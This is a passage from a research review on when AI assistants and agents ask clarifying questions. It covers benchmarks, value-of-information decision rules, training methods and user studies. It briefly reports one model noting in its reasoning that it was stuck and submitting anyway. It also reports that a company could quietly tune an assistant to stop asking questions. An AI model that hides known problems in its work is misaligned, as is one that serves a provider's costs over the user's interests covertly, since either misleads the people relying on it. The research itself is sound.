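Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, let the agent decide whether to ask. They took 300 tasks, half database queries and half software repairs, and introduced three to five gaps or contradictions into each. One query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions at any point. Many of the gaps become visible only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps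 when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request.

The table gives the results for the database tasks. A model passed if at least one of its three attempts was correct.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
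| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On the software tasks, pass rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks where guessing would almost never work, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. The figures therefore show that agents do badly when a request needs a question, but not how often ordinary requests need one.

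The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on a wrong belief and gave no sign of noticing a problem. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed one. In 45% of one group of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. This is better evidence than Su and Cardie's that a model can recognize a problem without acting on it, because nobody had told Claude to look for ambiguity. Being more willing to ask would help Claude in these cases, but it would do little for a model that hasn't noticed the problem.

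### Asking when nothing is missing

A fair test also has to include requests that need no question. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 reports of software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A language model shortened each report by removing details such as error messages. The coding agent then received either the full or the shortened report at random. A neutral prompt told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger prompt told it that asking was critical to success.

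In the next table, "missed" is the share of short reports where the agent asked no questions, and "needless" is the share of full reports where it asked any.

| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
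| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts with the stronger prompt. Llama 3.1 began asking about nearly every report, complete or not, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less often, even though the prompt told it to ask more. So adding "ask if unsure" to an assistant's instructions won't reliably produce better questions.

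Newer agents also ask about things they already know. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, 24% concerned one the user had left out, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the repetition was welcome, since agents asked most often when the user had wanted to review the work before it went ahead. For example, if Ruth has told her assistant to check with her before sending anything, it should ask "Shall I send this?" even though she has already said what to send.

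Users left out the most on information-finding tasks, but only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5% of these cases (23.0% and 11.8%). When agents on these tasks asked about an omitted requirement, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases, partly because 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task.

A model that gets the right result can also score badly if it asks too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores models on whether they identify what a user meant and deducts points for long conversations. K2-Think V2 had a relatively high success rate but a strongly negative score because it took so many turns. GPT-4.1, which almost never asked questions in Su and Cardie's tests, got close to the best possible score on this one. The same model can therefore look good or bad at asking questions, depending on how researchers set up the test.

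### Why models tend to answer first

One proposed cause, which Laidlaw and colleagues also point to, is training on ratings of single replies. Typically, a rater compares two possible next replies in a conversation. Suppose 100 raters judge replies to Ruth's request, and 60 of them would want sorting by client if they had made it. A reply that sorts by client looks right to those 60 immediately. A clarifying question could lead to the right result for all 100, but the raters have to judge the question without seeing that result.

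In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offered this explanation as speculation. They trained three small models to ask questions and compared two ways of deciding which questions to reward. One used an existing reward model, a program that had learned from 3.8 million ratings of single replies. The other simulated the user's response and rewarded questions that led to the right final answer. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the final answers matched the correct ones.

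| Model | Before this training | Rewarding single replies | Rewarding the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Single-reply ratings were a poor guide to which questions are useful. The explanation depends on such ratings favouring answers over questions, but this comparison can't test that because all its models always asked.

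*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared when models and people use clarifying questions, follow-ups and other ways of checking for shared understanding. Training a small model, Mistral 7B, on example conversations had no clear effect. The more it was then trained on preferences between replies, the less its timing of clarifying questions matched people's (a correlation of −0.78). Another method of preference training made all these checks rarer, by 7.0% on average.

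These results link the fault to preference training, but not specifically to judging one reply at a time. Raters who saw the whole conversation might still prefer an immediate answer because they dislike being questioned. In that case, the ratings would be accurate and the model would have learned a real user preference.

Coding agents may also guess because of how they are trained. Developers often train them on tasks that a program scores, and Trinh and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks of this kind give a lucky guess the same score as a careful question. This could explain why Qwen 3 Coder, which repairs software about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, never asked a question when Vijayvargiya and colleagues left the choice to the agent. When they made asking compulsory, it asked more questions than any other model, about six per report. The two models' similar ability suggests that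 asking depends more on training than on skill. Trinh and colleagues' finding that a smaller model asked better questions after training that rewarded them suggests the same.

Researchers could test the ratings explanation by showing two groups of people the same pairs of replies, one a direct answer and the other a clarifying question. One group would choose immediately, and the other after seeing how each conversation ended. If only the first group favoured the direct answers, the problem would be that people were judging single replies. Zhang and colleagues describe a way of collecting ratings from people that would suit the second group, but used simulated users in their own experiments.

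## Tests of rules for deciding when to ask

Developers who don't trust a model's habits can give it an explicit rule for when to ask, or train it on a reward that favours asking at the right moments. Researchers have tested both approaches. Most of the rules are versions of these five:

- Never ask. The assistant acts on the likeliest reading.
- Always ask, or ask a fixed number of questions before acting.
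- Ask until uncertainty falls below a threshold, for instance until the assistant is 90% sure what Ruth wants.
- Ask the question with the highest information gain, if the gain outweighs the cost.
- Ask the question with the highest value of information, if the value outweighs the cost.

A fixed threshold accounts for how unclear a request is but not for how bad a mistake would be. In the earlier mailbox example, a wrong act was 12 points worse than a right one, and Ruth's assistant had to be about 92% sure before acting without asking. If the difference had been 30 points, it would have had to be about 97% sure, so no single threshold fits both cases.

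Uncertainty is also hard to measure. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several language models answer the same request and groups the answers by meaning. If the answers vary enough, the method treats the request as needing a question and picks the one that most reduces the variation. But models may give varied answers to a request they could reasonably answer, or agree when essential information is missing. If every model assumed that Ruth meant clients, the measured uncertainty would be zero. *CLAIM* therefore adds a model to judge whether the request is complete, and another to settle disagreements.

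### Why information gain is not the same as value

Suppose Ruth writes, "Send this month's invoices to the accountant." The assistant doesn't know whether she is at her desk or on a train, and considers both equally likely. Asking her would give it 1 bit of information, the most any yes-or-no question can, but her answer wouldn't change where it sends the invoices.

The assistant is also 90% sure that she means the firm she has used for years, not the one she hired last month. Asking which firm yields less information:

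−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

But if the right firm is worth 10 and the wrong one −20, sending the invoices at once is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. If asking reduces the value by 1, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. An assistant that maximised the value of information would therefore ask Ruth which firm she means, while one that maximised information gain would ask where she is.

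Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. Suppose the assistant's reward is not a good outcome but log b(θ), the logarithm of the probability it gives to what the user really wants. Its expected reward is then −H(b), where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of its belief. If questions are free, the benefit of asking is exactly the expected fall in entropy:

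H(b) − E[H(b | answer)]

Information gain is the right measure if the only aim is to learn what the user wants. It is a poor measure when some of that knowledge wouldn't change the work, or when some mistakes are much worse than others.

### A comparison at different costs

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the value rule against never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking when the model's stated confidence fell below a threshold. The tasks were guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a customer would choose, and shopping online from requests with details removed. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

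The value rule matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned the rivals and the value rule needed no tuning. The table shows the net scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash for the two guessing games combined.

| Cost per question | Best rival rule | Rival's score | Value rule's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
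| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

Different rival rules did best at different penalties for asking, which is a good argument for calculating the value of each question. But the value rule lost at the two highest penalties. At 0.20 it would have done better by never asking, so the model must have overestimated what its questions would achieve. The calculation depends on the model's probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found less reliable for diseases than for animals. This is a serious weakness because a rule that accounts for stakes matters most in cases like diagnosis.

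The experiment also made the problem easier than it usually is. The model chose from a prepared set of questions, and the penalty for asking the tenth question was no higher than for the first, although a real user would probably find the tenth more annoying.

### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR, the system that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built around the value of information, writes its own questions. In its question-answering version, it goes through these steps each time the user sends a message:

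1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and rates from 0 to 10 how well each one fits the conversation. Dividing each rating by the total turns the ratings into weights.
2. The model drafts a response and scores it against each reading. The weighted average of the scores is the value of acting now.
3. The model writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each reading in mind, updates the weights, drafts a new response and scores it. The average score, minus the cost to the user of reading and replying, is the value of asking.
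4. If the best question is worth more than acting, REVOIR asks it and starts again with the user's real reply. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose the weights for Ruth's mailbox are 0.7 for clients and 0.3 for deadlines, and a response scores 1 if it fits her wish and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing clients without asking has an expected score of 0.7. A reply from Ruth would raise this to 1, so under REVOIR, the model asks when the penalty for asking is less than 0.3.

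Earlier methods generally assumed that the conversation ended once the assistant acted. REVOIR can also allow for a user who corrects a wrong result. If corrections cost Ruth nothing, acting first has a 70% chance of being right at once and a 30% chance of being right after she objects:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1

Asking is now no better than acting, so REVOIR acts. But this calculation assumes that Ruth catches every mistake and that a mistake does no harm before she corrects it. REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at one minus the weight of the most likely reading, regardless of how many mistakes the user would catch.

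REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only together, such as which client and which version of a contract Ruth means.

Its responses bring a further complication. The usual proof that information can't hurt assumes that the assistant chooses from the same list of acts before and after the reply. REVOIR writes new responses after each reply, and they might be poor. Suppose it writes K drafts and keeps the best, each draft has at most a probability δ of falling more than ε short of the best possible response, and rewards span a range D. On average, the draft it keeps then falls short by at most:

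ε + (D − ε)δ^K

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.3 and D = 1, this limit is about 0.34 for one draft and 0.05 for five. The proof's guarantee that asking helps applies only if the reply is expected to improve the best possible response by more than this limit. A good question therefore helps little if the model often does the job badly once it has the answer.

### Household tasks

In the household test, the assistant prepared meals in a text simulation with over 230 objects. The simulated users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score was the share of those preferences the assistant met.

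REVOIR's prompt included examples of users and their preferences. REVOIR met 58.8% of preferences for the users in those examples and 56.0% for new users. A policy that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task met 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The fine-tuned policy had the advantage of being able to ask questions while it cooked, whereas REVOIR had to ask all of its questions beforehand.

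REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked, which is surprising because that assistant collected more answers. The examples of what other people liked seem to be the reason. Without them, REVOIR met 51.5% and 49.5% of preferences, about the same as always asking, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. The rule seems to have reduced the number of questions, while the examples improved the guesses. Even without examples, REVOIR did better than the fine-tuned policy.

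### Correcting the assistant instead of answering it

The other test used questions with several possible meanings, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. The simulated user had one intended meaning, and a judge model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one setup, the assistant's answer ended the conversation. In the other, the user could reject the answer and explain what was wrong.

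The table gives the results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The rules based on information gain and value had the same word budget, and a message carried a penalty only if it went over that budget.

| Rule | Questions, no corrections | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
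| Information gain | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Value of information (REVOIR) | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.564 |

The scores are close together because the range was narrow. Answering at once scored 0.495, and a model that saw the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619. The methods differ more clearly in how many questions they asked. When the user could correct mistakes, REVOIR asked about half as many questions, while all the other methods in the table asked more.

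That did not always reduce interruptions. With corrections included, REVOIR's total rose slightly under this tight budget, from 1.9 to 2.2, but fell from 5.6 to 3.9 under the most generous one. For short factual answers, which a user can check and correct in a sentence, acting first is therefore a serious alternative to asking.

Other methods are better than REVOIR if users hardly mind answering questions. One method drafted twenty replies, took a vote on whether to ask, and kept the best draft. It scored 0.564 without corrections, but asked 5.6 questions and processed about seven times as much text as REVOIR did with the tight budget. REVOIR was the better choice for users who would answer another question only if it improved the score by more than 0.008 points.

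Larger models behaved differently when left to decide for themselves whether to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked few questions, and very few when its reasoning effort was set above "low". The extra reasoning brought limited and uneven improvements in its answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that reasoning models use the extra effort to compose a better answer instead of considering whether to ask. They saw similar trends in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. All three are their companies' smaller models, so the strongest ones may behave differently, but the results give little reason to expect that more reasoning alone will make a model ask.

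Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's results also showed how well an assistant can do by covering several readings of a question. With more than minimal reasoning, its immediate answers beat every method that asked questions. For the Santa question, it listed the actors in four productions. It helped that the judge didn't deduct points for length. A list is a reasonable reply to a trivia question, but an assistant that acted on every reading of Ruth's request would send her invoices to both accountants.

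### Training a model to ask

REVOIR has to simulate many replies before each decision. With the tight budget, it processed about four times as much text as the same model deciding for itself. Developers can instead train a model to decide when to ask, but what it learns depends on what they reward.

An early method rewarded questions that made an ideal answer more likely. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a description of the user and had it write an ideal answer to each request. A small model then held ten conversations with a simulated user who matched the description. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable, trained the small model on it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the new model's answers won 72% of comparisons with the original model's.

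When Andukuri and colleagues trained their model only on questions, it became worse at giving answers. They prevented this by also training it on its own answers. Training it on GPT-4's ideal answers instead made it invent things, perhaps because those answers relied on facts about the user that the conversation had not revealed.

*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) added the worst conversations as examples of what to avoid. The resulting model won 83.15% of comparisons with the original, while *STaR-GATE* won 73.83% in the same test. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. The *TO-GATE* model won 89.9% of the time when its answer came first and 76.3% when it came second. Dou and Liu averaged the two, but this 13.6-point gap is larger than the 9.3-point improvement they were measuring. Neither method taught the model whether to ask, since every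 training conversation included questions.

Zhang and colleagues, who rewarded questions by the final answers they led to, also trained models to choose between asking and answering. When a question and a direct answer did equally well, they favored the direct answer. The models asked about 56 to 61% of the time. The Llama 2 model scored 24.3, compared with 21.1 for always answering and 32.8 for a separate model that always asked. Asking at random, at the same rate, scored 23.4, so the model had learned only a little about when a question was worthwhile.

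Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the choice to ask separately from the quality of the question. Their method, CIGAsk, measures quality by how much the user's reply u raises the probability of the correct answer y*, given the rest of the conversation h:

log P(y* | h, u) − log P(y* | h)

A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities, so the measure doesn't shift as the model learns. The method calls this quantity information gain, but it covers only information about the correct answer, not about the user in general, so asking Ruth whether she is on a train would score zero. The measure also doesn't account for how much harm a wrong answer would do.

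The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus beyond the reward for a correct answer.

On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports, the larger of two trained models scored 0.795 out of 1 for its answers. It asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Before this stage of training it had never asked, and an untrained model left to decide when to ask did so more often on clear requests than on ambiguous ones. This is a large improvement, but because only about 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, roughly three in five of the trained model's questions would still concern clear requests.

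### Telling the model what a question costs

A user who is driving may prefer one short question to a long list of possible answers, while someone at a desk may prefer the list. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to adjust to such preferences. It could guess, list several answers or ask one question. Its reward was:

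accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the prompt includes the values of α and β. The researchers generated many conversations with different penalties, found which kind of response scored highest on average, and trained Gemma 2 9B on the best examples of that kind. The table shows how often the trained model asked a question at each value of α, compared with two stronger models that were given only instructions, without this training.

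| Model | Questions free | Cost of 2 | Cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, instructed | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

The trained model asked less as the penalty for questions rose, and in further tests it adjusted to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted in the wrong direction. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction but listed several answers too often, so it earned a lower reward than the trained model on ambiguous requests despite being more accurate. The size of that difference depends on the penalties. The highest setting deducted 5 points for every word, which few real users would consider reasonable.

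Choosing the right requests to ask about was harder than asking less often. Berant and colleagues examined cases where raising α from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the model asked. The trained model made the right change in 45% of these cases for general questions and 62% for financial ones.

A stated cost can also serve someone other than the user. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model to write out a table of payoffs for the user and for itself, then choose the response that does best for both. The model's own payoff includes the length of its response, which represents the cost of running it. In one example, they paused the model, added a charge for text to the user's side of the table, and let it continue. The model then gave a direct answer instead of asking a clarifying question. They present this as a way for companies to make such trade-offs explicit. But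 a company could also use this method to discourage questions that cost the company money, and Ruth wouldn't know why her assistant had stopped asking.

### What simulated users cannot show

In these experiments, language models played the users who answered the clarifying questions, and a simulated user can have information that a real one lacks. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method, the simulated user saw the correct answer before replying to the model's question, whereas a person who asks who won a match doesn't know who won. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but weaker hints could remain. Even on questions with only one meaning, Llama 2 scored 38.3 when it always asked for clarification, compared with 25.4 when it answered directly. Hints plausibly explain part of that gain, though training may also account for some of it.

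Simulated users may also be better than real ones at catching mistakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read conversations, including REVOIR's, and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Six of those ten looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. If real users overlook such mistakes, acting first and waiting for corrections will work less well than it did in the test.

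The simulated users were also more patient than people are likely to be. In one variation, they brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still did well, but the users brushed off questions at the same rate however many it had asked. Ruth might answer the first question carefully, hurry through the third and close the window at the fifth. No simulation can establish how much of a burden each question is to her, because the researchers choose that value themselves.

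Finally, a simulated user answers from a fixed wish or description. If Ruth hasn't decided whether former clients are important, these tests can't show whether a question would help her decide or push her towards an answer she would later regret.

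## Studies with people: what users gain and pay when the model asks

A real user can lose patience with a question, misread it, or give an answer that she later contradicts. In five studies, people answered a model's questions and researchers measured how much those people benefited. The results mostly favour asking. But most participants took part for pay, and one study found that people check an assistant's work less carefully after answering its questions.

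### Five minutes of questions

Li and colleagues released their study of GATE in October 2023 and published a revised version in 2025. They classify ways of specifying a task by whether the user supplies examples or free text, and by whether the process is passive or interactive:

| | Passive: the model doesn't choose what to ask | Interactive: the model chooses what to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Supervised learning: the user labels a set of examples | Active learning: the model picks the most useful examples from an existing pool, and the user labels them |
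| Free text | Prompting: the user writes instructions | GATE: the model writes its own questions |

They tested three kinds of GATE question:

- An invented example for the user to judge, such as an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine: Mixing Cultures and Flavors".
- A yes-or-no question, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- An open question, such as "What hobbies or activities do you enjoy in your free time", and why.

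They had also tried letting people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent or lost track of the task.

The aim is to reduce both the user's effort and the mismatch between the task she wants and the task the model infers. Li and colleagues told the model to ask the most informative questions it could while keeping them easy to answer, but they didn't have it calculate the trade-off. To compare methods, they gave every participant five minutes and measured the mismatch.

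Spending five minutes answering questions is worthwhile only if the answers guide enough work. If Ruth takes five seconds to file a message, she could file sixty in that time. Answering questions would therefore waste time if she had only thirty messages, but it could save her more than eleven minutes if she had two hundred and the assistant filed them all correctly.

The study had 388 participants, most of them from Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant used one method in one of three domains: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 asked the questions. Participants then judged a set of test items, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had told it. In the email domain, it had to predict which strings each person thought were valid, whether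 or not the person was right.

For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes writing instructions. In the article domain, two more groups labelled real news articles. One group received articles chosen at random, and the other received articles drawn from 15 clusters of similar articles.

The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer. If f(x) is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and f̂(x) is the predicted probability of yes, this is

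p(correct) = 1 − |f(x) − f̂(x)|

so a higher score means a smaller mismatch. Li and colleagues calculated the improvement over knowing nothing about the user after each minute, and took the area under the resulting curve.

| Domain | Test items | Open questions compared with written instructions | GATE compared with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 16 | Significantly better | Significantly better for all three kinds of question |
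| Stealing bread | 28 | No significant difference | Significantly better for all three |
| Email addresses | 54 | Significantly better | Significantly better only for invented examples |

In the article domain, open questions also beat both ways of labelling real articles.

The email result is weaker than it looks, because open questions beat written instructions but were not significantly better than giving GPT-4 no information. The written instructions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. That may be chance, but some participants also described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, and later accepted "user@domain.edu".

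The score also depends on how quickly a method works. Suppose one method raises p(correct) by 0.10 in the first minute and no further, while another raises it by 0.02 a minute and reaches the same level after five minutes. The first has an area of 0.45 and the second 0.25. When Li and colleagues compared only the final predictions, GATE still generally did better, but the improvement was not always significant. The study is therefore better evidence that questions get information from people quickly than that they get more of it in the end.

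Participants generally found that GATE took no more mental effort than writing instructions, and that yes-or-no questions and examples took less. People who wrote instructions also overestimated how much they had covered. In the article domain, their average coverage rating fell from 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test items to 3.9 afterwards. In the domain about stealing bread, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8. This supports the case for letting the model lead, because people who think their instructions are complete have no reason to add to them.

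### Did the questions change people's minds?

If a question influences what the user wants, the model may predict her answers well because it helped to produce them. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing people who had answered GPT-4's questions with people who had only written instructions. Similar shares of the two groups said yes to each test item, so the researchers concluded that the questions had not shifted people's preferences.

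The check would have caught a large shift in one direction, but it could easily have missed smaller ones. In the article domain, it compared about 90 people with 30. On an item that divides people evenly, chance alone could produce a gap of around 20 percentage points between groups of that size. The check would also miss opposite shifts that cancel out. If a question about former clients led some people to include them and as many others to exclude them, the share saying yes would stay the same.

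The study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now very old. Li and colleagues reran the predictions with GPT-4o, using the same conversations. Open questions still beat every alternative for articles but fell behind for email addresses, because GPT-4o took careless answers more literally. A stronger model therefore doesn't necessarily make better use of what people say about themselves. For example, one participant said that an address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted an ordinary address that had one. GPT-4 predicted this despite the earlier answer, but GPT-4o didn't.

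Mixtral, an open model of the time, did about as well as GPT-4 overall, but it tended to stay on one topic too long. When one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else. After many more questions, the participant asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for an emergency.

### Training a model to ask about a picture

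GPT-4 received only instructions on how to ask. STaR-GATE and TO-GATE later trained models to do it, but tested them on simulated users. M R and colleagues trained a model with simulated users and then tested it on people. The training works like this:

1. A language model splits a long description of a photograph into at least twenty details and writes a check for each, such as "Is the caution sign weathered?"
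2. The system hides between one and fifteen of the details, and the model writes a short request from the rest. One request mentions a yellow caution sign but not the black horse and buggy on it.
3. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, questions a simulated user who knows the full description. It gets one question for each hidden detail and then writes its own description of the picture.
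4. Another model checks which of the hidden details the new description contains.

The reward is the share of the missing information that the assistant recovers:

u = Σ wᵢ χᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the hidden details

Here χᵢ is 1 if the final description contains detail i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the importance of that detail. For each request, the assistant had 32 conversations, and training reinforced the ones that recovered more than average. Details that the assistant could have guessed turn up in most conversations, so they do little to distinguish one conversation from another.

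In training, M R and colleagues set every weight to 1, so a tree in the background counted as much toward the reward as the horse and buggy. The system hid important details more often, and unequal weights barely changed the test scores. But neither version accounts for the picture's purpose, so the reward would be the same for a furniture catalogue and a cookbook.

They trained two versions of the assistant. One practised with a patient user who answered everything. The other practised with a user who could stop at any point. If the assistant has a budget of B questions, the probability that this user answers no more than b of them is

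P(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5

With ten questions, for example, there is about a 35% chance the user answers five or fewer. The next table shows the share of hidden details each version recovered on 78 new pictures.

| Assistant | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% | about 28% |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

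Training hardly helped when the assistant couldn't ask questions, so nearly all of the gain came from the conversations rather than from better guesses. Training with impatient users brought no advantage, even in later conversations with impatient users. When the trained models could choose when to stop asking, they asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

### The same assistant with real people

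M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study (they published their plan in advance) with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture, and answered up to fifteen questions, one at a time, stopping whenever they liked. An image generator then drew the picture once. Everyone did three rounds with the untrained assistant and three with the version trained on patient users, in random order. Both versions asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped.

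The researchers measured the match by using a model to turn texts and images into lists of numbers, then calculating how similar the lists were. The first two rows of the table show how much the match improved from the participant's own request to the final result.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in match, picture to photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain in match, description to full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
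| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Text generated by the assistant | 5,563 tokens | 2,698 tokens |

The trained assistant's advantage in picture match was 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.024) after adjusting for the photograph and the number of questions. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody asked the participants whether they could see it. The advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions, but not significant when they answered one or none.

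People answered about two fewer questions per round with the trained assistant and finished 94 seconds sooner. They also read and wrote about 37% more words, because the questions and answers were longer. Some of the time saved may have been waiting time, since the trained assistant generated less than half as much text, most of it hidden reasoning. M R and colleagues caution that none of these figures measures how tiring the questions felt.

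Training led the assistant to ask broader questions, which is a little surprising. The untrained model asked narrow questions such as "What color are the lanterns?", while the trained one more often asked which "specific details" or "elements" a part of the picture should include. An audit of the trained model's conversations with simulated users found a similar pattern. For 81% of the hidden details that users revealed, the question had named only the topic and not the property, and 31% of the answers revealed two or more hidden details.

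Broad questions work well when the user can see the answer. A participant asked "What should be included in the foreground?" can look at the photograph and describe it. If the assistant asked Ruth which specific details her sorting should include, she would have to write instructions again. The experiment is good evidence that training with simulated users can make a model more useful to real ones. It is weaker evidence that the model can work out which of a user's unspoken wishes matter most, which is the harder part of the argument for letting the model lead.

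### How people feel about an assistant that asks

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose replies by how well the rest of the conversation would go, with a penalty for the amount of text it involved. Then 201 crowd workers wrote documents with either this assistant or one that had ordinary training. Those who used the new assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time. But it also made suggestions, such as adding an anecdote, so the gains can't all be attributed to its questions. In separate tests with simulated users, a model without this training that was told to ask questions sometimes asked when nothing was unclear, which interrupted the conversation for no benefit.

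In these studies, the researchers set the task, but in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), participants brought their own health questions. This is closer to ordinary use, because people with a symptom often don't know which facts about it are relevant.

In the first round of interviews, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for several turns before answering to one that answered straight away and asked afterwards. One said the assistant that asked first was more like talking to a doctor. In the next round, the assistant placed its questions within long answers, and only one person in ten answered any directly. Others hadn't noticed the questions or didn't think they mattered, and one took them for "rhetorical questions". Counting the questions a model asks can therefore overstate how much it learns from them.

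For the main study, the researchers displayed the assistant's questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. The 130 participants used both this assistant and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Google model it was based on, in random order and for at least three minutes each. The new assistant asked a specific clarifying question in its first reply in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for the ordinary one.

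When participants compared the two assistants directly, they found the new one more helpful, more relevant in its questions and better suited to their situation. They had no clear preference on ease of use or efficiency. Although they thought the assistant that asked was better, they also had no clear preference about which one they would choose for a future question. This last result matters most for judging whether questions drive users away.

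The benefit may also depend on the kind of request. Conversations about the cause of a symptom were longer with the assistant that asked (5.0 turns compared with 3.3). Conversations about other health questions, such as how to manage a known condition, did not differ significantly in length. In the earlier interviews, some people with these other questions preferred the ordinary assistant because they only needed a thorough answer.

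The two assistants in the main study also had different screen layouts, so the layout may explain some of the preference. Sayres and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were medically better. Feeling understood is a benefit in itself, but it can make people less careful.

### Less checking afterwards

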